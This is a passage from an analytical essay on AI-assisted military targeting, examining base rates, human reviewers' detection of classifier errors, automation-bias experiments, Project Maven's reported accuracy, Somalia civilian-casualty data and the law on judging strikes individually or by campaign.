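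Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, challenged the distinction between individual and statistical evidence in a 2003 book on profiling. He argued that evidence that seems individual also relies on generalisations. A commander who spares a man because he opens a bakery at five every morning relies on the generalisation that few fighters do so. A commander who trusts an informant relies on how often similar informants have been right. Prosecutors use DNA evidence even though its strength depends on how rare a genetic profile is in the population.

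Schauer's argument is hard to answer, and it rules out the strictest version of the fourth view. But generalisations differ in how specific they are. The generalisation that men who load rockets onto launchers are fighters has few exceptions, and an observer can often see why a particular man might be an exception. There are many more exceptions to the generalisation that men who change phones often are fighters, and most of them can't be identified from phone records.

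### Using a score to start an investigation

A more moderate position allows a score to justify investigating someone but not to complete the verification that they are a lawful target. Similarly, police in many countries need less evidence to stop someone than a court needs to convict. The moderate position suits classifiers, which are good at finding a few thousand people worth examining among a million.

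Anyone who holds this view must explain what completes the verification, because an analyst who rechecks the same phone records adds nothing. Wolf distinguishes between asking whether the software's data look plausible and checking a feature that the software did not use. The second is much more useful, especially if the new evidence would probably have been different had the person been a civilian. An intercepted order to fire a rocket would qualify, but confirmation that the person is a man would not.

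The base rate still matters after the investigation. Suppose analysts find independent evidence that is 20 times as common among fighters as among civilians. For a listed person in the city with 30,000 fighters, the chance of being a fighter rises from 74% to 98%. In the city with 3,000 fighters, the same evidence raises it from 21% to 84%, which leaves about a one-in-six chance that the person attacked is a civilian.

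This position keeps most of what is right in the fourth view. It requires someone to look for evidence about the particular person, including evidence that might clear him, and presumes he is a civilian if nobody finds any. But the investigation may produce more probabilistic evidence. If a score identified fighters as reliably as a uniform does in a well-disciplined army, and the attacker had checked this among the people it was about to attack, it would be hard to explain why the law should accept the uniform but not the score.

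### When a method of listing people becomes indiscriminate

There must still be some share of wrong identifications at which the method itself is unlawful, whatever an attacker learns about individuals. Wolf suggests that an extreme, uncorrected error rate might make a method indiscriminate, but gives no figure.

The most lenient limit on a classifier's error rate would require only that it do better than chance, since any classifier that does so can distinguish fighters from civilians to some extent. If 3% of a city's adults are fighters, about 97% of the people on a random list of adults would be civilians. A classifier whose list was 90% civilians would therefore pass, and nine in ten strikes based on that list would be aimed at civilians.

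A limit of one half is easier to defend. Above it, a person on the list is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, and an army that attacks people because they are on the list should expect to attack more civilians than fighters. If a classifier finds 90% of fighters, civilians make up half the list at a false-positive rate of 2.8% in the city with 30,000 fighters and 0.27% in the city with 3,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier would be within the limit in the first city but well outside it in the second.

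The same software could be indiscriminate in one city and not in another, and courts have treated weapons in a similar way. In 2007 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić of crimes that included rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges found that the rocket could not hit specific targets at the range from which his forces had fired it, and they did not have to decide whether it would have been accurate enough at a shorter range.

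An army might defend strikes on the people at the top of its list by showing that the software gets most of those names right, but this does not show that the software can distinguish people further down. In the earlier example of three thresholds, moving from the middle threshold to the loosest added 40,900 names, of which 95% belonged to civilians. The army should apply the limit separately to each band of scores, so that accurate names at the top cannot compensate for nearly random ones at the bottom.

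No treaty or court has adopted a limit of one half on the share of wrong names in a target list, and staying below that limit would not by itself make a list lawful. If 40% of the names were wrong, the rule on doubt and the duty to verify would still prevent the commander from attacking people merely because they were listed. The limit would only identify methods too inaccurate for an army to lawfully attack based on their results.

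Wolf's condition is that humans have not corrected the errors, so the relevant figure is the civilian share of the list after human review. In the city with 3,000 fighters, civilians make up 79% of the list before review. If reviewers kept every fighter on the list, they would have to remove at least 73% of the civilians to bring the civilian share down to half, and about 97% to bring it down to 10%.

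## Whether human reviewers catch a classifier's mistakes

All four views rely to some degree on people to catch a classifier's mistakes, but researchers have rarely measured how well military reviewers do this.

### What review does to a list

Wolf uses "detection rate" for the share of a classifier's false positives that reviewers catch. The result of review also depends on the share of real targets that reviewers wrongly reject. Suppose a list has 37,000 names, as Lavender's reportedly did at its peak, and 10% of them are wrong before review. It then contains 3,700 civilians and 33,300 fighters. The figures in the table are for reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of the fighters.

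| Detection rate | Civilians left | Fighters left | Wrong share after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,515 | 31,635 | 10% |
| 20% | 2,960 | 31,635 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 31,635 | 5.5% |
| 90% | 370 | 31,635 | 1.2% |

In general, if w is the wrong share before review, d the detection rate and r the share of real targets that reviewers reject, then

wrong share after review = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − r)]

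If d equals r, as in the first row, the reviewers do no better than if they rejected names at random. The list gets shorter but no more accurate. Reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors do better, but they reject 1,665 fighters along with 740 civilians, so more than two thirds of their rejections are mistakes. A superior who wanted more targets would have some reason to complain, even though the reviewers had spared 740 civilians.

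### Rereading the data or finding new evidence

In Wolf's plausibility test, a reviewer rereads data the software has already used, unlike in a check on a new feature. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the software's whole calculation in the time a military operation allows, so the test relies on judgment or even gut feeling.

A plausibility test can catch faulty data, such as a file that mixes up the calls of two men with the same name. It is much less effective when the data are correct but a civilian's records resemble a fighter's, as with the refrigerator repairman whose phone records matched those of a man storing rockets.

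New evidence can separate wrongly listed civilians from fighters. Suppose reviewers obtain employment records that the software never had, and find proof of a full-time civilian job for half of the wrongly listed civilians and 5% of the fighters. If they reject everyone shown to have such a job, the share of civilians on the list falls from 10% to 5.5%.

An experiment with doctors supports Wolf's distinction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with or without an AI system's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. In one version, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four combinations. The history improved their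 performance on average, but the AI's prediction did not.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment, where participants stuck to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent, though both drew on the same X-ray. A target reviewer who made the same mistake would become too confident. Suppose a listed man has a 10% chance of being a civilian, and she judges his phone records three times as typical of a fighter as of a civilian. If she counts that as new evidence, she will lower the chance to under 4%. But the software has already used those records, so the chance is still 10%.

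Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names and checked only that the target was male. This check may use information the classifier didn't, but it catches only women. If women make up 1% of the 37,000 names, the check removes 370 of the 3,700 civilians and lowers the share of civilians on the list from 10% to 9.1%. If they make up 4%, it removes 1,480 and lowers the share to about 6%. If the classifier already treats being a woman as strong evidence against membership, the list will include few women and the check will remove almost no one.

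### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, can lead reviewers to leave civilians on a target list. Reviewers can also take fighters off the list because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) reports a May 2025 test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the researchers then gave participants advice that was right or wrong at random, said it came from either an algorithm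 or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

When an algorithm advised them in the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. Those rates include rounds in which the algorithm was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

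The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. These figures probably exaggerate how often people discount good advice. About 44% of all rounds came with an algorithm's advice, which would be about 519 of the cadets' 1,180 easier rounds. The researchers' percentages rest on 516 trials, so they seem to have included nearly all the easier rounds with advice. If so, many of the "rejections" were rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

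The 8.3% leaves out cases where a cadet misidentified an aircraft and then got the same wrong answer from the algorithm. The cadet had no reason to switch, so the study did not count this as automation bias. Cadets therefore did not necessarily catch the other 91.7% of the algorithm's errors. If a reviewer and a classifier both mistook a civilian on a target list for a combatant, the civilian would still be approved for attack.

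The cadets also had an easier job than someone reviewing a target list. They could compare each picture with a guide, and no such guide exists for membership of an armed group. They gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas a reviewer knows from the start that software has picked the name. Still, of the groups in these experiments, the cadets are the most like working officers, and their lower rate of automation bias is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it may reflect their training, but the study cannot show that, because the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

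*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is based on that survey, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each country. When an algorithm gave the advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. People also switched more often in the harder rounds. These figures include switches after both right and wrong advice, so they measure how much people relied on the algorithm, not how often it misled them.

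People deferred much more when they had nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot warned them that it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed the same share of right and wrong answers, it would have fallen to about 46%, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken.

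Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model real military procedures, and remembering a symbol is very different from reading an intelligence file. But their participants were unsure of their own judgment and never learned whether they had been right, and many target reviewers are in the same position. An officer with 20 seconds and a summary of phone records is probably more like these participants than like a cadet with an identification guide.

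Trained analysts may still do better than the volunteers in such experiments. Among the studies covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The other four studies all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations. Analysts in a war know that lives depend on their checks, but they also have an incentive to approve names quickly if their superiors are demanding more targets.

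Review can fail even without bias because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, an army's procedures can require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. If officers approve names in seconds because their commanders have told them to, training them to be more sceptical will not help much until the commanders change the order.

### A judge and a risk score

Courts offer better field evidence than armies because researchers can run randomized experiments there. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge had to decide whether each person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or could go free on a signed promise. A formula based on age and criminal history recommended one or the other, and the judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

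In the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, when the judge could not see the formula's recommendation, the judge required no cash from 195 of the 344 people for whom it recommended bail (57%). When the judge could see it, the judge required no cash from 162 of 335 such people (48%). The recommendation had some influence, but the judge still rejected it about half the time when it called for bail.

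Even so, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was right about who would commit a new crime if released without bail. Following the formula in every case would have been worse, because it would have imposed bail on more people who would not have committed a crime. But the judge's departures from the formula were not necessarily correct, so an army that reports how many names its reviewers reject has not shown that they reject the right ones.

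The comparison with targeting has limits. The judge predicted what someone would do, while a target reviewer tries to establish what someone already is. The judge also held a hearing, and a person wrongly made to pay bail could challenge the decision afterwards, which a person killed by mistake cannot do. The formula assessed everyone arrested, whereas a target reviewer sees only people the software has picked out. The results are also interim and come from one county.

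### Error rates, time and hidden scores

Telling reviewers the error rate could make them more careful or less. If 10% of names are wrong, an officer who has approved 50 in a row has almost certainly approved at least one civilian. Knowing the rate might make her recheck them. But if she hears it as "90% accurate", she might check less carefully. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, although the advice was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues also cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. None of these experiments gave people an error rate and measured how many errors they caught, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

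More time helps only if reviewers can use it to learn something. Holbrook's participants could look at the unmarked image, which no longer contained the answer, for as long as they liked, and they still gave way more than half the time to a robot whose answers were random. Similarly, a reviewer would probably learn less from ten more minutes with the same phone records than from one call to someone who knows where the man works. Wolf also lists the selection, training and working hours of reviewers as possible precautions, and a tired officer may miss even evidence in front of her.

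Hiding the score is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. In the bail trial, hiding the recommendation had no measurable effect on accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. An army could apply part of this idea by having reviewers investigate people without seeing their scores, and attacking only those whom both the reviewers and the software identify as fighters.

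If every file the reviewer sees comes from the target list, she can infer that the software has marked each person, even if its score is hidden. The army could mix in files of people the software had not marked, and discard any approvals of them. It could also make her record a judgment before revealing the score. The cadets and Holbrook's participants committed to an answer first, and some still gave way, so this would not prevent deference, but it would show how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgment after seeing the software's.

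### What an army would have to record

To calculate a unit's detection rate, an army must know how many civilians its reviewers rejected and how many they approved. It cannot work this out from the number of rejections alone. Suppose a unit reviews 1,000 names, 100 of them civilians', and rejects 95. It may have caught 50 civilians and wrongly rejected 45 fighters, or it may have rejected names at random and caught only nine or ten civilians.

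For every name the software proposes, the army would need to record:

- the score, the threshold and the version of the software
- what the reviewer could see, and any other source she consulted
- her judgment before she saw the score, if the army hid it, and her final decision
- her reasons and the time she spent
- what the army later learned about the person, and how.

The last item is the hardest because the decision determines what anyone can later observe, which is called the selective labels problem. When a judge required bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not see what the person would have done if released without it. In war, a strike may destroy the evidence of who the target was, so the army has to check a sample of both approved and rejected names before anyone attacks.

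Suppose a separate team investigates all 95 rejected names and finds 50 civilians. It then investigates 200 of the 905 approved names, chosen at random, and finds 11. That suggests there are about 50 civilians among all the approved names, meaning the reviewers caught about half of the civilians, a detection rate of 50%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 36% to 67%, but it would rule out a claim that reviewers catch nine errors in ten. The team needs better evidence than the reviewers had, or it will repeat their mistakes and overstate the detection rate.

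The army could also use such records to find out whether reviewers add any information that the software's data lack. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a statistical test of whether experts' predictions still carry information about the outcome after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. For a target list, the test would check whether reviewers reject civilians more often than fighters among people with the same phone records and the same score. It can detect useful knowledge even in reviewers who are less accurate than the software overall. In the paper's medical example, doctors' decisions contained information that a screening tool lacked, although the tool was arguably more accurate.

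A quicker method is to slip the files of known civilians into the reviewers' queue without telling them. If they reject 50 of 100 files, their detection rate for people like these is probably between 40% and 60%. The files should belong to people whom the software wrongly marked and investigators later cleared. Nurses with ordinary phone records would be too easy to recognize as civilians, so the test would overstate the reviewers' detection rate. The army would also have to block these names from every strike list, because reviewers will approve some of them.

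## Whether classifiers or human analysts make more mistakes in the field

Defenders of targeting software argue that critics should compare it with the people it replaces, not with a perfect record, because armies attacked the wrong people long before they had classifiers. If analysts working without software would have put 40 civilians on the commander's list of 200, a classifier that puts 20 there is an improvement, even if reviewers catch none of them.

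### Wood's case for autonomous weapons

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that the rule of distinction binds the people who attack, not their equipment, since a bomb cannot tell civilians from combatants. This is a reply to critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot do so reliably. Wood still requires a weapon that identifies targets by their uniforms to recognise uniforms about as well as a soldier would in a similar situation. Its user must also know what it does badly and keep it away from places where that would matter.

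Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilian staff inside. The attacker can bomb the building, which would kill everyone in it, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress. The drone would kill all the soldiers but also shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The target is valuable enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, so either weapon would satisfy proportionality. Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone because of the duty to minimise civilian harm.

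One objection is that the drone, unlike the bomb, picks out the cleaner and shoots him, so his death is not incidental. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The only attacker is the person who launched it, who directed it at the command centre. This is persuasive when the target is a building that is a military objective, but it doesn't carry over easily to a target list, where each strike is aimed at one person. If that person is a shopkeeper, his home contains no military objective that the commander could say she was aiming at.

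Wood also accepts that when nobody is fighting, a machine probably can't, in practice, distinguish fighters without uniforms from civilians. He adds that people can't either, and that the law often requires both to hold fire until someone takes part in hostilities. So matching human performance is not always enough. If analysts are wrong about 60% of the people they name and a classifier is wrong about 55%, the classifier is better, but an army should not bomb people based on either's identifications.

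### When fewer mistakes create a duty

Where both methods meet the legal minimum, comparing their error rates can decide which one to use. An army has to choose its methods with civilian harm in mind, and Schmitt has suggested that it could sometimes breach that duty by not using such software. If the classifier would halve the number of civilians on the list and take no more time, a commander would struggle to justify relying on the analysts. The same would be true of relying on the classifier if the analysts were more accurate and she had time to use them.

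Judging whether classifiers or human analysts make more mistakes requires error rates for both. In a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, the National Academies expect users to compare a new system with their own performance without it. But the team behind Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting AI, had no baseline for human performance, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project. She told The Wire China that the team found it hard to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people.

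### Maven's published accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Most public information about its performance comes from Manson's reporting, some of it through two reviews of her book: Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an earlier and more favourable figure from the first combat trials. The only direct comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which The Kyiv Independent summarises.

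| Conditions | Maven's reported performance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First week of combat trials, December 2017 | About 80% accurate on people, vehicles and buildings | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, against green jungle | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
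| Identifying tanks, published in 2024 | About 60%, or 30% in snow (soldiers: 84%) | The Kyiv Independent |

The first two rows may measure different things, which could explain why they look contradictory. If software finds 80 of the 100 vehicles a drone films but also marks 100 rocks as vehicles, someone could call it 80% accurate even though 56% of its detections are wrong.

The comparison between soldiers and Maven has the same ambiguity, because the published percentages leave out how many civilian vehicles each mistakes for tanks, the figure that matters most for civilians. Suppose a road holds 100 tanks and 100 civilian lorries. Soldiers recognise 84 of the tanks and mistake ten lorries for tanks, while the software recognises 60 tanks and mistakes two lorries. The soldiers find more tanks, but 11% of the vehicles they would attack are lorries, against 3% for the software.

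These numbers are also old. In 2017 the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and Maven's developers have retrained them many times since. In Ukraine the developers collected new satellite images of Russian tanks, and the scores recovered, though not immediately. The review *Point, click, destroy* says Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre long afterwards, but does not date that figure.

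More recent evidence consists mostly of general statements. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, says that performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no error rate. In March 2026, Air Force Times still used Bloomberg's figures of 60% and 84%, but presented them as rates for objects in general, not just tanks. It also quoted Ihor Matviyuk, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate covers only missed targets, and an army could miss many targets without hitting any civilians.

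A US Air Force experiment in 2025 tested AI on a different task, drafting plans of action. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the AI produced more plans, and faster, but some contained subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. An officer has to know a lot about sensors to notice that. So even if the newest systems make fewer mistakes than the 2017 ones, those that remain may be harder for people to catch.

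### Ninety per cent confident and 25% right

Maven's collapse in the Philippines is an example of what engineers call brittleness: software works in the conditions it learned from and fails when they change. A better-documented case is a US Air Force test in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* relays the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Developers first gave an experimental program data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. When they then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time.

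Both stages were tests, although Air Force Times later described that result as performance in real conditions. Conditions in a war could be worse, because an enemy hides its missiles and may build decoys.

Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence, because its estimated accuracy was 90%. This matters for Sari's proposal that an autonomous weapon should hold fire when its confidence falls below a set threshold. With the threshold at 85%, a weapon using this program might have kept firing even though three in four of its identifications were wrong.

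### Correct detections and wrong conclusions

A system like Maven's object detector usually just identifies people and vehicles in an image, which is simpler than determining whether someone may lawfully be attacked. Two incidents show how this ability can save civilians or endanger them.

In the first, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, the software detected the man in less than a second. The software did far better than the analyst here, and a false alarm would have required only a second look at the screen. An army could reasonably use such a detector as a civilian alarm even if half of its alarms were false, because missing a person is the error that matters most in this role.

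The second took place during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi writes in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

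If Barakat is telling the truth, Maven made no mistake by the measure its developers would use, because it detected a vehicle that was there. People then decided that the vehicle was hostile. A study that compared detection rates would count this as a success for the software, even though the three men might have been safer if it had been worse at detecting vehicles.

### Somalia before and after Maven

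Shabibi examined whether Maven changed the number of civilians killed in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published the analysis with The Intercept, where it appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It compares the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces. Airwars compiles these records from local reports and official statements, and the death counts are minimums. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures.

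| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. If the 153 strikes after December 2017 had killed as many civilians per strike as earlier ones did, they would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike.

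Even this increase may have been due to chance. About nine of the earlier strikes were harmful (one in seven), compared with 31 or 32 of the later ones (just over one in five). With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of harmful strikes runs from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17.

A real increase would have plausible causes other than Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the "near certainty" policy for strikes there. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes could have produced more strikes, and more harmful ones, without any new software. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars' count of 276 strikes and ground operations during Trump's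 first term, compared with 67 under the two previous presidents.

Maven may also have had little to do with many of the later strikes. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They came to use it over time, but the record of which strikes it supported is classified. If it supported a quarter of the 153 strikes, about 42% of that quarter would have had to harm civilians for Maven alone to raise the overall share of harmful strikes from 14% to 21%.

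The article acknowledges much of this. It names the other causes and says that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Its main finding is that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the figures are equally weak evidence that Maven increased the harm. The headline in The Intercept puts the arrival of AI and the rise in deaths side by side, which suggests a stronger conclusion than the data support.

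The Pentagon could get much better evidence by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. It would still have to check that officers had not used Maven mainly for the harder cases.

### How often people misidentify targets

Studies of American operations show that misidentification by humans is a major cause of civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who reviewed civilian casualties for the US military, attributed about half of the civilian deaths that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. For The New York Times in 2021, Azmat Khan visited the sites of air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The two reviews covered different wars and different kinds of incident, so their figures need not match.

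Both figures are shares of the cases in which civilians were harmed, so they can't be compared with a classifier's error rate. Suppose misidentification explains half of these cases. If civilians are harmed in 20 of 1,000 strikes, misidentification led to the harm in 10 strikes, or 1% of the total, but if they are harmed in 200, it did so in 100, or 10%.

The Somalia data allow a very rough estimate of the share of all strikes that hit misidentified people. Before Maven, about one strike in seven reportedly harmed civilians. If half of those strikes were misidentifications, as in Afghanistan, then about one strike in 14, or 7%, hit someone the attackers had wrongly taken for a fighter. That looks slightly better than the 10% reported for Lavender, but it includes only mistakes that someone noticed and reported. If a strike killed a civilian alone on a road and the US announced that he was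 a militant, the mistake might never have been recorded.

### The Kabul strike

Human analysts made the best-known recent misidentification without any targeting AI. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts who had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours believed he was working for Islamic State and mistook the water containers he loaded for explosives.

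The analysts watched for eight hours, 1,440 times the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each name Lavender produced, and still got it wrong. The Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A man visiting several addresses and loading heavy containers looks like a bomber to someone who already assumes he is one. As the analysts kept watching, they collected more observations like these but none that would have tested the assumption.

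They remained confident after the strike. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only on 17 September, after journalists had investigated. Simpson's program also reported high confidence in wrong answers, but because it gave a number for every answer, developers could compare its 90% with its actual results. They could also correct the program and run it again on the same data. The analysts of 29 August can't repeat their assessment without remembering what happened, and no public record gives the probability each of them assigned to Ahmadi being a terrorist.

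Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team has claimed the ten Afghans would be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. The claim is partly plausible. The inspector general found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, and a detector that found a shepherd in under a second might have found the child too. But the analysts had seen the car, the driver and the containers, and a program that draws boxes around people and vehicles would not have shown them that the containers held water. It might even have strengthened their suspicion by keeping a more complete record of Ahmadi's stops.

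### Different work and uncounted victims

A fair comparison would give analysts and software the same targets, which rarely happens in the field. Analysts usually watch a place that someone has already chosen, such as a road where an informant has reported tanks, while software searches whole regions. If 50 tanks are spread over 100 square kilometres and the software makes ten false detections per square kilometre, 95% of its detections will be wrong even if it finds every tank. An analyst watching one road may make hardly any false identifications but miss 45 of the tanks. Members of the Maven team similarly argued to Manson that their algorithms were meant to search areas no person could cover and pass the results to people for checking.

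Someone also has to establish who the dead were, and armies often fail to do so. The Intercept (2019) describes a strike in Somalia after which US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later the command admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* attributes between 91 and 167 civilian deaths to US action there, while the US has confirmed five.

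The same campaign reportedly killed between about 3,200 and 4,900 militants. Civilians were at most 0.2% of the dead by the official count and between 2% and 5% by Airwars' count. If an army used its own count as the human baseline, its analysts would look nearly perfect and no classifier could beat them. A classifier judged by the same kind of count would also look nearly perfect.

Official counts can improve. In 2026 the US accepted that it had killed more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen the year before, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But official reporting on Somalia has become less informative since Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Air Force Times relays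 a Politico report that the Pentagon cut US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. The cut came in early 2026, shortly before or during the weeks when Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day. One person cannot investigate that many strikes, so the largest known use of the software may produce very little evidence about its mistakes.

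### Fewer mistakes per strike, more strikes

Even a fair comparison of error rates would leave out speed. Suppose analysts working unaided approve 50 strikes a week and are wrong about 10% of the targets, so that five strikes are aimed at civilians. A classifier that halves the error rate but lets the army carry out 500 strikes a week raises that number to 25. For fewer civilians to be attacked by mistake, the error rate has to fall by a larger factor than the number of strikes rises. With ten times as many strikes, it would have to fall from 10% to below 1%.

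A tenfold increase in the number of targets struck per day is realistic. CSIS says that striking 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the US could have done before the Maven Smart System, which now displays Project Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. In exercises, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that one unit's targeting cell cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. No published error rate for Maven has fallen by close to a factor of ten.

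An army could instead keep to the same 50 strikes a week and have its analysts spend the time saved looking for evidence that each target was a civilian. Both the error rate and the number of mistakes could then fall. CSIS suggests that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and with enough analysts that may be possible. But one officer described his work with Maven to Manson as agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Whether software spares civilians depends at least as much on how an army uses the time it saves as on whether the classifier or the analyst identifies targets more accurately.

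## Whether the law judges each strike or the whole campaign

A faster campaign also makes mistakes easier to foresee. If each strike has an independent 10% chance of hitting the wrong target, ten strikes have a 65% chance of including at least one mistake. A thousand strikes would include about 100 mistakes, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. The commander could defend each of the 1,000 decisions by showing that the target was 90% likely to be lawful, even though she knew before the campaign began that she would attack about 100 wrong targets.

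Philosophers call a similar problem the preface paradox. An author can have good reason to believe each sentence in her book, and also to write in the preface that some of them must be wrong. She doesn't have to act on that knowledge, but a commander has to ask whether knowing about the total errors across a campaign changes what she may do.

Mistakes often share a cause, which makes the total less predictable. Suppose the 1,000 targets come from ten databases, and each database has a 10% chance of being so out of date that all 100 of its entries are wrong. The army would still make 100 mistakes on average, but there is a 35% chance that it makes none. If one entry is wrong, the other 99 in its database are wrong too.

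### The case for judging each attack

The main rules in Additional Protocol I refer to single attacks, though one attack can involve many bombs. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits "an attack" that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and Article 57(2) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When they joined the treaty, Britain, Germany and several other states declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack considered as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. On that reading, a raid on an airfield by 20 aircraft could count as one attack, but a month of raids on unrelated targets would be hard to call one attack.

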